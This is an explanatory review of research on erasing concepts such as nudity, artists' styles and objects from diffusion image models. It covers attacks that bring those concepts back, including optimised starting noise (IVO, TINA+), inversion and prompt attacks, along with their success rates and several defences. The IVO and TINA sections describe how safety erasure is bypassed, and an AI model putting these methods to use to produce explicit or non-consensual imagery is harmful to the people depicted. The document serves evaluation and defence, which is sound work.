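The errors follow a pattern. In SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion, Staniszewski and colleagues looked for correlations between the numbers within small patches of the latent. The 20 strongest averaged 0.155 in inverted latents and 0.036 in random noise. The errors were largest where the picture was smooth, as in a plain sky, and the inverted noise varied too little there. Most of the error came from the first tenth of the inversion steps, and replacing the early steps with ordinary added noise largely corrected it. An uncorrected inverted latent therefore carries a faint outline of its picture, unlike random noise.

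### Latents that reproduce an erased picture

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) used inversion to test nine erasure methods on six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a kind of fish). They argued that if a model had truly lost a concept, no starting noise that was plausible as a random draw would produce a good picture of it.

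They inverted each test picture on the erased model, with the picture's caption as the prompt. They used ReNoise, a refinement of DDIM inversion that repeats the noise prediction several times at each step to reduce the error. Then they generated a picture from the resulting noise and measured its similarity to the original by PSNR, which is higher when the pixel errors are smaller. At 25 decibels, the typical error is about 6% of the full brightness range.

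All nine erasure methods failed this part of the test and made almost no difference to inversion. The reconstructions averaged about 34 decibels for nudity, 29 for churches and 27.5 for Van Gogh. A classifier recognised a church in 96% of the reconstructions from each model that had supposedly lost churches, the same rate as for the original Stable Diffusion.

Whether the noise was plausible is harder to judge. For a latent $z$ of $k$ = 16,384 numbers, the negative log-likelihood under the bell curve from which the software draws its noise is

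$$\mathrm{NLL}(z)=\frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi)+\frac{1}{2}\|z\|_2^2 .$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of randomly drawn latents averages about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. A lower NLL means a higher likelihood, but a plausible latent is one whose NLL is close to the usual range. A latent made entirely of zeros has the highest likelihood, with an NLL of about 15,000, but it produces a poor picture because the model was not trained on anything like it. For one church picture, Rusanovsky and colleagues found a latent with an NLL of about 23,050, roughly two standard deviations below the average. When they cut the picture into small patches and shuffled them, the latent's NLL was 23,890, seven standard deviations above the average, and reconstruction quality fell to 15 decibels.

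They summarised the results for each concept as a ratio. With $E$ for the pictures of the erased concept, $R$ for ordinary photographs from MS COCO and $\mathcal N$ for random noise,

$$d(E,R)=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(E),\,\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)}{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(R),\,\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal N)\big)} .$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how much one distribution must be shifted to turn it into another. A ratio near 1 means that the latents of forbidden pictures are about as typical as those of ordinary photographs. Successful erasure should make the ratio large. The highest value was about 2.4, for parachutes after ESD, but the original model already had a ratio of 2.17 before any erasure.

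The ratio can hide a large change, however. After the erasure method EraseDiff was used to remove nudity, the latents of the nude pictures were more than five times as far from random noise as in the original model, which is too far to call them plausible, at least for this method. The ratio was only 0.54 because the latents of the ordinary photographs had moved even further away. Taken alone, that ratio would suggest that EraseDiff had completely failed to erase nudity.

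A more basic problem is that the NLL depends only on the length of $z$. Rearranging all 16,384 numbers leaves it unchanged, so it cannot detect the correlations that Staniszewski and colleagues found. A typical NLL also doesn't mean that a random draw is likely to land near $z$, because practically every random draw has an NLL in the same narrow range, whatever picture it leads to. The tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues are a better guide to how often an erased concept returns by accident, because they used ordinary seeds.

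Rusanovsky and colleagues also asked whether each picture had only one such latent. They used five target pictures per concept and at least ten unrelated photographs as starting points. They compressed each photograph into a latent, then adjusted the latent until the decoder turned it into the target picture. Searches that began from different photographs ended at different latents, because the decoder can turn different latents into nearly identical pictures. Inverting each of these latents gave a separate starting noise.

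These were far apart, with an average cosine distance of 0.61 to 0.81 depending on the concept and method, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means no relation. The pictures were somewhat less accurate than before, at about 23 decibels for churches and Van Gogh. Rusanovsky and colleagues concluded that fully erasing a concept may be intractable. Finding and blocking the latents one by one would certainly be hopeless, but a change to the denoising network can affect many of them at once.

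### How IVO adjusts the noise

Inversion alone returns a picture that the tester already has. *The Illusion of Forgetting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called Initial Latent Variable Optimization (IVO), which produces new pictures that follow a prompt.

IVO starts from the DDIM inversion of a reference picture that shows the forbidden kind of content. It then changes the noise in small steps, guided by gradients, until the erased model's noise predictions for an unsafe prompt resemble those of an ordinary model:

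$$\min_{z}\;\big\|\epsilon_{\text{erased}}(z,t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{ordinary}}(z,t,c)\big\|_2^2 .$$

IVO keeps the prompt $c$ fixed and changes the starting noise, whereas P4D, a prompt attack on erased models, solves a similar matching problem by searching for new text. A second comparison, with the ordinary model's prediction for an empty prompt, keeps the search focused on the kind of content in the reference picture. IVO also stores noise that has worked and tries it with other prompts, which saves most of the computation.

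Li and colleagues ran more than 500 unsafe prompts through erased models and the original, and compared the mean and variance of the predicted noise at each step. FMN's predictions were very close to the original's, with a discrepancy of 0.12, and attacks against it succeeded 85.1% of the time. AdvUnlearn, which trains a model on adversarial prompts, had a discrepancy of 5.16 and an attack success rate of 8.65%. This suggested to them that a larger gap goes with more successful erasure, and that closing the gap might undo it.

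The measurement is a poor predictor of IVO's own success, though. AdvUnlearn had the largest discrepancy in that comparison, but IVO did much better against it than against RECE or STEREO.

The attack probably works because erasure methods rarely train on such noise. ESD, for example, trains on latents that the model produced from randomly drawn noise. Few of these latents already contain the outline of a forbidden scene, so the training has little effect on how the model processes one that does.

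### Results against eight erasure methods

Li and colleagues compared IVO with four attacks that change the prompt: SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk. All eight erased models came from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A picture counted as a success if at least two of three automatic detectors flagged nudity. The table shows the results on two sets of prompts. MACE and SPM are two other erasure methods.

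| Erasure method | Best of four prompt attacks, 118 prompts | IVO, 118 prompts | IVO, 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SPM | 60.5% | 96.6% | 100% |
| UCE | 46.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| ESD | 55.5% | 59.7% | 98% |
| AdvUnlearn | 3.4% | 57.1% | 100% |
| MACE | 11.8% | 37.0% | 92% |
| RECE | 10.2% | 33.9% | 38% |
| STEREO | 4.2% | 12.7% | 10% |

On the larger set, IVO's mean success rate was 58.5%, while the prompt attacks' means ranged from 21.3% to 30.2%. Choosing the best prompt attack for each model would raise the average to 36.5%, still 22 points below IVO. Almost all of that gap comes from five of the models. The gap is four points on ESD, and there is none on FMN.

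AdvUnlearn's training against adversarial prompts held every prompt attack to a success rate of 3.4% or less, but gave far less protection when the attacker changed the starting noise. STEREO, which also searches during training for ways to recover the erased concept, resisted noise attacks much better.

Li and colleagues write that IVO succeeds more than 70% of the time against most erased models. This is true of six of the eight models on the 50-prompt set but only three on the 118-prompt set. The smaller set is easier for an attacker because they kept a prompt only if the ordinary model had produced unsafe pictures from it in all ten attempts. The 118 prompts came from I2P and had to meet a looser requirement.

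The comparison may also overstate IVO's advantage because the older attacks did unusually badly. Li and colleagues report that, against ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk brought back parachutes in 0% of cases and Van Gogh's style in 2%. Its developers had reported 54% and 32% against the same erasure method. Li and colleagues used different prompts and may have used stricter detectors, but a gap this wide suggests that their UnlearnDiffAtk baseline was not set up to work as well as it could.

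Part of IVO's success also comes from extra attempts, because it draws several times from its store of noise for each prompt. In a separate test on AdvUnlearn and MACE, plain prompts with ordinary random noise succeeded 4.4% of the time with one picture and 57.7% with 40. With 40 draws from the optimised noise, the rate was 93.0%. The optimisation clearly helps, but extra attempts alone produced more than half of the increase from 4.4% to 93.0%.

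IVO's success rate varied widely for other concepts. Against seven erasure methods, it restored Van Gogh's style in 69.4% of cases on average. The rate was 90% against RECE, which had been among the strongest defences against nudity. Against five methods, IVO restored parachutes in 83.2% of cases, tench in 48.0% and garbage trucks in 46.4%. AdvUnlearn let through 4% of the attacks for tench but 60% for parachutes. A method that blocks one concept well may therefore fail to block another.

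### What the attacker needs and gains

The main version of IVO needs the erased model's weights, a second model for comparison and a reference picture that already shows the concept. It is unclear what further harm an attacker who already has all three could do with it.

In the main experiments, an attacker would have hardly any reason to use the method, because the comparison model was the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, which can already draw the erased concept without an attack. Li and colleagues reply that a developer might never publish the unerased version, in which case an attacker would use some other public model. They partly tested this by using erased models for the comparison. With models treated by ESD, UCE or AdvUnlearn, success rates in a few combinations stayed between 84% and 100%. With models treated by RECE or STEREO, they fell to between 18% and 56%. But these models also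 derive from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the tests do not show how well an unrelated model would work.

Li and colleagues also report success rates of 82% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 90% on FLUX, using noise they prepared on an older model. The safeguard in these tests was Safe Latent Diffusion, which does not change the model's weights, so the results are weak evidence of how well erasure would hold in the newer models.

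The attack would matter more if a company released only the erased version of a model that was much better than any public alternative. Even then, an attacker could fine-tune the model instead. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on a few samples revived erased concepts. Fine-tuning requires the same resources as IVO and gives the attacker a model that works from ordinary prompts and noise.

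IVO mostly followed the prompt for the scene rather than simply copying the reference picture, so the reference limits the attack less than it seems to. With one reference picture and 50 prompts, the average similarity between the new pictures and the reference never exceeded 0.44 for any prompt, while pictures that the ordinary model made from the reference's own noise averaged more than 0.5. An attacker with one explicit picture of a stranger could therefore try to generate a different scene or a different person, which adds to the harm.

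IVO can also work without a matching reference, though less often. In a test on sexual content, it succeeded 84% of the time when it started from a sexual picture and 68% when it started from random noise. For violence, the rates were 66.7% and 46.7%. However, IVO depends on the model having had some earlier exposure to the concept. It never succeeded on F-Lite, which its developers had trained only on carefully filtered pictures.

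Optimised starting noise mostly cannot be used on hosted services, because they do not let users supply a latent. Some accept a picture as input, however, and Li and colleagues show examples of passing optimised noise to an image-to-image model as a picture. They give no success rate for this black-box version.

### Testing erasure with inverted noise

*M-ErasureBench* includes this kind of input in a standard test. Weng and colleagues used ESD, UCE and Receler (an erasure method with adversarial training) to erase ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. For each class, they generated 150 pictures with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, inverted them into noise, and generated new pictures from that noise with an erased model. They used an object detector to check whether the class had come back.

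In the white-box test, they ran the inversion on the erased model. In the black-box test, they ran it on the original model and used the erased model only to generate the images. The table gives the results with an empty prompt, where erasure did worst. The last column shows the results with IRECE added, the defence Weng and colleagues propose.

| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts naming the object | Inverted noise, white-box | Inverted noise, black-box | White-box with IRECE |
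|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5% | 92.9% | 57.3% | 35.1% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 94.9% | 95.2% | 54.4% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 94.4% | 79.0% | 42.2% |

Receler's adversarial training had kept the success rate of Ring-A-Bell's prompts to 14.8%, but it made no difference in the white-box test. UCE had almost the same rate in both tests. A likely reason is that UCE edits only the matrices through which text enters the network. With an empty prompt, the edited model probably behaves much like the original, so noise optimised on one also works on the other.

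In Weng and colleagues' black-box test, naming the erased object in the prompt lowered the rates to 39.5% for ESD, 34.7% for UCE and 28.0% for Receler. The name activates the erasure, which works against the optimised noise.

The "black-box" attacker still needs fairly privileged access, because they must be able to give the erased model a latent of their own, though they do not need its weights. The test covers only images of harmless objects generated by the original model, so its rates may not apply to nudity or to real photographs.

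IRECE intervenes once, partway through denoising. It uses the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each position in the picture responds to the name of the erased concept, to mark the region where the concept is forming. If $M$ is 1 inside this region and 0 elsewhere, and $\xi$ is fresh random noise, the new latent is

$$z_t^*=(1-M)\odot z_t+M\odot\xi ,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. Denoising then continues, and the model fills the gap with something else. In many of the examples, the object disappears and its surroundings remain intact.

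The reduction was large but uneven. With IRECE, trucks came back in only 9% to 27% of cases in the white-box test, but automobiles still came back in 63% to 82%. Because IRECE is part of the sampling code, it could help a service that accepts latents or pictures from its users, but it cannot protect a model that people download.

### Training the denoising path itself

To protect released weights, the developer has to change what the model does with the noise. Komaei Koma and colleagues suggest carefully choosing the noises used to train the model during erasure. Most random noises do not lead to the forbidden concept, so training on them wastes updates, and a model can take only a limited number before its other pictures get worse. Their method, Adaptive Noise Sampling, draws 20 starting noises, generates a picture from each and uses a classifier to score how clearly the concept appears.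 It then trains on the four noises with the highest scores, giving higher scores more weight. In a batch with an average score of 0.2, a noise that scores 0.8 counts four times as much as an average one.

In the test with ordinary seeds, this lowered the rate at which nudity came back from 7% to 2% for ESD and from 25% to 10% for EAP, another erasure method. FID, a measure of picture quality, improved slightly for ESD but worsened from 16.70 to 17.75 for EAP. The models also resisted Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk better, but both of these attacks change the prompt. Komaei Koma and colleagues did not test noise that an attacker had optimised, and they describe the result as a reduction, with no guarantee for the worst case.

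*VisualErase*, by Xiang and colleagues, is the most direct defence so far against attacks through the noise. It trains the model on pairs of pictures, one showing the concept and the other an edited copy without it. The copy is a realistic version of a Van Gogh scene, the same portrait with a different face, or the same person with clothes on. Everything else stays as similar as possible. The model learns to denoise a noisy version of the first picture into the second.

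To do so, Xiang and colleagues turn the DDIM estimate of the clean latent around. They ask which noise prediction would make that estimate equal to the edited copy, $z^{\text{ref}}$:

$$\epsilon^{\text{redir}}_t=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z^{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

The entry from the earlier example has $z_t$ = 1.0 and $\bar\alpha_t$ = 0.36. Its original clean value is 1.0, and the correct noise prediction is 0.5. If its value in the edited copy is 0.2, the new target is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 1.1. A network that predicts 1.1 will estimate a clean value of (1.0 − 0.8 × 1.1) / 0.6 = 0.2, and so move towards the edited picture.

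The model learns this target twice, once with the picture's prompt and once with an empty prompt. The empty prompt is essential. Xiang and colleagues used TINA+, their inversion attack that uses no text, to attack models from which they had erased Van Gogh's style. The attack succeeded 66% of the time when the model had learned the target with only the picture's prompt, 2% with only the empty prompt, and 0% with both. A further term keeps the model's predictions for the edited pictures close to the original model's. FID was 14.7 with this term and 22.0 without it, compared with 14.0 for the original model.

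Training only the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, the same matrices that UCE edits, left TINA+ with a 46% success rate. Training all the attention layers reduced this to zero.

They tested the finished method on three concepts with seven attacks, six of which work through prompts or text embeddings.

| Erased concept | TINA+ on the original model | TINA+ on STEREO | TINA+ on VisualErase | Highest of seven attacks on VisualErase |
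|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 76% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Taylor Swift's likeness | 100% | 94% | 6% | 8% |
| Nudity | 42.4% | 47.5% | 0% | 0.1% |

STEREO's results under TINA+ are especially informative because it had stopped nearly all the text-based attacks on these concepts. VisualErase also needed less training time for Van Gogh's style, 14.2 minutes against 30.0 on one graphics processor, although neither figure includes the time spent preparing the pictures. For Taylor Swift, three prompt attacks had non-zero rates, but Xiang and colleagues examined the eight pictures that produced those rates and found that none looked like her.

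The result for nudity depends heavily on how the pictures are judged. Xiang and colleagues counted a picture only if explicit anatomy was recognisable, which they tested by combining LlavaGuard's answers to two questions with NudeNet's score. With NudeNet alone, VisualErase's rate was 19.5% under TINA+ and 30.5% under UnlearnDiffAtk, the second of which is higher than STEREO's 25.4%. Many of NudeNet's detections were blurred areas, male torsos or armour, so the stricter test is probably more accurate. But it missed four of the 19 explicit pictures in the set of 83 they used to choose its thresholds, so some of the zeros may leave out a few real failures.

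Xiang and colleagues did not test VisualErase against IVO, which differs from TINA+, the other inversion-based attack, in a way that could affect the result. TINA+ looks for noise that reproduces a given picture without any text, while IVO combines optimised noise with an unsafe prompt and uses an ordinary model as a guide. VisualErase trains both the prompted and the unprompted path, so it has a good chance of resisting IVO as well. However, its training set for nudity contained only 109 pairs, and an attack that starts from a scene unlike any of them would be a harder test.

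## What a recovered image proves about the model's knowledge

By choosing the starting noise, an attacker can make a model draw a concept that had been erased from it. Some researchers conclude from this that the concept never left the model. Suppose Van Gogh's style has been erased from a model, but the model still draws a picture in that style when given an empty prompt and carefully chosen starting noise. The prompt cannot have suggested the style, they argue, so the model's weights must still contain it.

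The weak point of this argument is the noise. In Stable Diffusion it consists of 16,384 numbers, as many as the latent of the finished picture, so it can encode the whole picture. If the tester calculated the noise from a Van Gogh painting, the style of the recovered image may have come from the weights, the noise or both.

### TINA and the fixed-point condition

Xiang and colleagues made the strongest form of the argument in March 2026, when they presented an attack called TINA. It starts from a picture of the erased concept and uses DDIM inversion on the erased model to trace the picture back to a starting noise. The same model then generates a picture from that noise. Both steps use an empty prompt, so an erasure method that acts on words has nothing to act on. Xiang and colleagues called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists.

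TINA's main technical contribution is its correction for the errors that build up without a prompt. The exact formula for $z_t$ itself contains $z_t$, and ordinary DDIM inversion only approximates it. TINA looks for the fixed point, the value of $z_t$ that the formula returns unchanged. It starts from the ordinary estimate and adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{fp}}=\big\|a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)-z_t\big\|_2^2 .$$

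Here $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. TINA makes 25 adjustments at each of 50 steps.

In the earlier one-number example, $a_t$ was 0.75, $b_t$ was 0.35 and $z_{t-1}$ was 1.1. Ordinary inversion returned 1.035 instead of the true value, 1.0. Suppose the network's prediction for any value $z$ is $z - 0.5$, which agrees with both predictions in that example. For 1.035, the formula gives 0.75 × 1.1 + 0.35 × 0.535 = 1.012, so the mismatch is 0.023. For 1.0, it gives 0.75 × 1.1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 1.0, so the mismatch is zero.

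The correction made a large difference. On a model from which ESD had erased the tench, TINA brought the fish back in 70% of cases, compared with 46% for a version with too few adjustments and 30% for ordinary inversion with a text prompt. Across eight erasure methods, TINA succeeded in 71% to 98% of cases for nudity and 44% to 80% for Van Gogh's style.

The 44% result was against STEREO. The failed reconstructions kept the target picture's layout but lost its brushwork and colours. Xiang and colleagues thought STEREO might have disturbed the model's representation of the style, but they still took the 44% as a sign that a substantial part of the knowledge had survived.

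### A network that had learned nothing

In August 2026, Xiang and colleagues reported a result that undermines this reasoning. They ran the test on an untrained denoising network with random weights, so any recognisable Van Gogh or Taylor Swift in its output is a false positive. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target in the network's output.

| Method of inversion | Van Gogh's style | Taylor Swift |
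|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DDIM inversion | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA with added noise in place of the first steps | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

TINA found Van Gogh's style more often in the random network than in the model treated with STEREO, so the 44% is not evidence that STEREO left the style in the model. A better reconstruction does not make the test more trustworthy either, because the more accurate inversion produced more false positives than the ordinary one.

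A network that always predicts zero noise is an even simpler example of how a false positive can arise. Its reverse step is $z_t = a_t z_{t-1}$, which only shrinks the latent. If $\bar\alpha$ is 0.01 at the last step, the resulting "starting noise" is the picture's latent at a tenth of its size. Generation then multiplies it by ten, and the trained decoder turns it into the original picture, although the denoising network has contributed nothing.

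A random network does not predict exactly zero, but Xiang and colleagues observed similar behaviour in one. The latent's values shrank during inversion instead of growing towards the size of random noise, as they normally do.

### The energy test

TINA+ adds a check on the size of the latent at every step. Xiang and colleagues call its squared length, $\|z_t\|_2^2$, the latent's energy. The training formula for adding noise to a picture gives the energy to expect. For a clean latent $z_0$ and $D$ numbers, the mean and variance are

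$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|_2^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D,\qquad v_t=2(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2D+4\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\|z_0\|_2^2 .$$

The score $r_t$ is the number of standard deviations between the observed energy and this mean:

$$r_t=\frac{\|z_t\|_2^2-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}} .$$

At the noisy end, where $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 0, the latent should look like pure noise. With $D$ = 16,384, its squared length should have an expected value of 16,384 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 16{,}384}$, or about 181. A squared length of 8,192, half the expected value, is about 45 standard deviations too low and would practically never occur by chance.

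The test also works partway through the inversion. Suppose the clean latent has a squared length of 10,000 and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.36. The expected squared length at step $t$ is then 0.36 × 10,000 + 0.64 × 16,384 = 14,086, with a standard deviation of about 150. The network that always predicts zero would shrink the latent to a squared length of 3,600, about 70 standard deviations too low.

TINA+ adds a penalty to the fixed-point loss when the score falls too far:

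$$\mathcal L_{\text{eng}}=\max(0,\,-r_t-10)^2 .$$

The tolerance of ten standard deviations allows a squared length as low as 14,574 at the noisy end, 11% below the expected value. It is this generous because inverted latents are not random draws, and a stricter limit would disturb valid inversions. There is no penalty for a latent that is too long, because the false reconstructions came from latents that had collapsed.

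TINA+ also replaces the first tenth of the inversion with ordinary added noise, much as Staniszewski and colleagues had proposed. On the random network, this change alone left many false positives (see the table), and adding the penalty removed them.

Xiang and colleagues built the score into the search, rather than using it only to reject suspicious results after the inversion, so that a false reconstruction would visibly fail as a picture. The 0% in the control therefore shows that the TINA+ search no longer finds a false reconstruction, but a different search might find one that passes the test.

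### Results on erased models

Xiang and colleagues tested TINA+ on twelve erasure methods and four tasks: nudity, artistic style, objects and celebrities. They applied each method only to suitable tasks. The table compares TINA+ with UnlearnDiffAtk, the prompt attack with the highest average in every row.

| Erased concept | Erasure methods | UnlearnDiffAtk, average | TINA+, average | TINA+, range |
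|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 8 | 57.5% | 91.7% | 73.7–100% |
| Van Gogh's style | 8 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 46–74% |
| Church | 8 | 49.8% | 89.5% | 78–94% |
| Garbage truck | 8 | 39.3% | 79.3% | 66–90% |
| Parachute | 8 | 56.8% | 88.5% | 80–94% |
| Tench | 8 | 32.3% | 75.0% | 64–82% |
| Three celebrities | 2 | 48.3% | 82.0% | 46–98% |

The repair lowered the success rate only slightly on trained models. For Van Gogh's style, the average over the same eight erasure methods was 69.5% with TINA and 66.8% with TINA+, while the rate on the random network fell from 60% to zero. The energy test therefore distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one. TINA+ also worked on PixArt, which uses a transformer instead of Stable Diffusion's type of network. After ESD had erased parachutes from PixArt, ordinary prompts never brought them back, but TINA+ did in 42 of 50 cases.

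The nudity figures depend on NudeNet. Under the stricter judge from *VisualErase*, TINA+'s rate against STEREO was 47.5% instead of 97.5%. The original model's rate under that judge was similar to 47.5%, so the lower figure does not mean that STEREO had removed more than it seemed to.

Attacks whose success rates vary little between erasure methods are harder to interpret. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered churches in 98% of cases from a model treated with Forget-Me-Not, a weak method, but in only 4% after Scissorhands, which badly damages a model's other pictures. TINA+ had almost the same rate on both, 92% and 90%. This may be because, as Xiang and colleagues believe, all these methods cut the link between words and pictures but leave the pictures' content in the weights. But the same pattern would appear if any reasonably intact diffusion model could reproduce a church from noise calculated for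 that purpose, whether or not its weights still contained information about churches.

Xiang and colleagues also optimised noises for four objects, each of which ESD had erased from a different network. They passed each object's noises through the network it had been erased from and plotted the internal activations. The noises themselves did not form groups, but the activations formed a separate cluster for each object. They consider this consistent with surviving representations of the objects, but the clusters could partly reflect differences between the four networks. Running all the noises through one network, including noises for an object it had never learned, would be a better test.

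### What a test of length cannot detect

The energy test shares a weakness with the likelihood measure in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* because both depend only on a latent's length and ignore how its numbers are arranged. A chessboard pattern of +1 and −1 has a squared length of exactly 16,384, so it would get a perfect score at the noisy end even though it is clearly not noise. The test removes the false positives that depend on a collapsed latent, but information can still enter through the noise in other ways.

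A random network is also a weak control, because it does not work as a diffusion model at all. A stricter control is a network that has learned to remove noise from pictures but has never seen the concept. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, happened to run such an experiment three years before TINA+. They took a model trained only on pictures of dogs and used DDIM inversion to reconstruct pictures of dogs and other subjects. The average error was 0.073 for both dogs and human faces, and 0.074 for churches. The model reconstructed galaxies slightly better than dogs, with an error of 0.067.

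The energy test would probably not have distinguished dogs from churches. The distances and angles that Zhu and colleagues measured between inverted latents imply an average squared length of about 185,000 for dogs and 187,000 for churches. Pure noise would average about 196,600, which is higher than for Stable Diffusion because their model works on more numbers. The unfamiliar churches were slightly closer to that value than the familiar dogs. The latents did differ in other respects, since a simple classifier could tell the two kinds apart with 99% accuracy.

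The dog model can draw a church if someone gives it the right starting noise, but it does not know churches in any ordinary sense, because random noise makes it draw dogs. If the existence of the right noise were enough for knowledge, the dog model would know churches, faces and galaxies, and no developer could ever erase anything from a model.

Xiang and colleagues could reply that their case is different because they used a latent model, gave an empty prompt to a network that expects text, and checked the energy at every step. TINA+ might fail on a text-to-image model trained without churches. If it did, its success on erased models would be much stronger evidence that they remember churches. Until someone runs this control, the 89.5% for churches shows that the erased models still work as diffusion models, and only suggests that they remember churches.

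A tester can reconstruct a picture accurately without finding the noise from which the model would naturally generate it. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) compared inversion methods on cases where the true starting noise was known. Methods based on fixed-point iteration, such as ReNoise, could produce good pictures but estimated the original noise worse than plain DDIM inversion. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* relied on ReNoise, and TINA+ solves a similar fixed-point problem by gradient descent.

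### Steering away from a concept or removing it

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) use several kinds of test on the same erased models and distinguish two possible effects of erasure. In guidance-based avoidance, the concept's name no longer leads the model towards the concept, but the model could still draw it if something else led it there. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes much less likely to draw the concept under any guidance. The name may still guide the model towards the concept, but the model then draws the nearest thing it can.

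The study erased ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, two of which it introduced. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so the model gets worse at drawing the concept. The task-vector method first trains a copy to draw the concept more often, then changes the original model's weights in the opposite direction.

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. The "learned embedding" attack fits a new text embedding to 100 example pictures. For "finished picture", the original model runs the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model runs the rest. For "extra noise", the tester adds more noise than usual at each step and keeps the best of 24 pictures. The last column gives accuracy on concepts the developer did not erase.

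| Erasure method | Name as prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned embedding | Finished picture | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
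| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear to work when the prompt is the concept's name. On the other tests, UCE and both versions of ESD consistently do badly, as would be expected if they mainly steer the model away from the concept, while gradient ascent consistently does well, which is consistent with removing the concept from the model.

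The results for RECE and STEREO show why one test is not enough. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against RECE in only 7.2% of cases, but a learned embedding recovered the erased concept in 58.2%. STEREO resisted all the text attacks and the extra noise, yet when the original model had started the picture, STEREO completed it with the erased concept in one case in five. When the original model ran only the first five steps, this happened in 3.2% of cases for STEREO and 36.5% for RECE. Lu and colleagues also found individual cases in which extra noise recovered a church from models that had resisted both text attacks.

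The two categories are therefore extremes, and some methods fall between them. Lu and colleagues examined how the images changed as they made each erasure stronger. Gradient ascent and the task vector tended to produce one consistent substitute for the concept, while ESD produced varied images, more like those from an empty prompt. But Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a method that only steers can also produce a consistent substitute.

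Some test scores are weaker evidence of what a model knows than they appear. In the inpainting test, the model had to fill a blank square in the middle of a picture. The square covered only about a fifth of the area, and the classifier judged the whole picture, so even gradient ascent had a success rate of 61.7%. The similarity score for the square alone is more informative. On that measure, STEREO filled in the least of the concept. The task vector had resisted the text attacks but did little better than UCE here, and it could still complete a recognisable *Starry Night*.

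The finished pictures raise the same question as TINA+, because the original model starts them. A diffusion model sets a picture's large features early, so the erased model may only be adding details to a church that is already there. Gradient ascent's 3.2% shows that an erased model does not always complete a church that the original model has started.

A low score may also mean that the erasure has damaged the whole model. Gradient ascent and STEREO had the lowest accuracy on other concepts, about 52%, compared with 75% for UCE. General damage probably explains part of what looks like thorough removal. It cannot explain all of it, because a model that still draws half of the other concepts recognisably should draw more than 6% of the churches if it had lost nothing specific to churches.

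### How much the tester supplies

The tests' results differ partly because the tests give the model different amounts of information. In the TINA+ study, the rates for churches on STEREO were 10% with the best prompt attack and 78% with TINA+. A prompt attack supplies a few words, while TINA+ supplies 16,384 numbers calculated from the picture the model is supposed to reproduce. A learned embedding supplies several hundred numbers, fitted to many examples, and then has to work for new pictures. A success reveals more about the weights when the test supplies less information.

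Even an image recovered with a learned embedding doesn't prove that the model retained knowledge of the subject, because researchers developed the technique to teach models new subjects, such as a user's own pet, from a handful of photographs. The embedding might describe an erased fish as a combination of shapes and colours that the model still has. New pictures are better evidence than copies, but Zhu and colleagues also made new pictures, of modest quality, of unfamiliar subjects with frozen models, including their dog model, by searching near the inverted latents of 1,000 examples.

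Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, looked for remnants of the concept inside the network instead. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, to find features that responded to the concept in the original model but had weakened after erasure. During generation, they added a fixed signal built from the original values of those features. They kept the prompt, starting noise and weights the same, and tested whether one signal worked for scenes they had not used to build it.

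This brought the concept back in 40 of 67 combinations of concept and erasure method, while random signals of matching strength rarely had any effect. Objects and nudity accounted for 26 of the 40. The total is somewhat inflated because Shi and colleagues counted the better of two versions of the test for each combination. On their own, the versions succeeded in 22 and 37 cases. Some successes also recovered only textures, such as cat fur without a cat.

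Tests fixed in advance gave weaker results. On a model from which UCE had erased cats, the signal produced a detectable cat in 7 of 48 pictures, and the random signal produced none. Three human raters accepted 10 of 20 pictures made with the signal and 1 of 20 made with the random one. On FLUX, the signal restored a breed of dog in 11 of 48 pictures and random signals did so in 8, a difference that could easily be chance.

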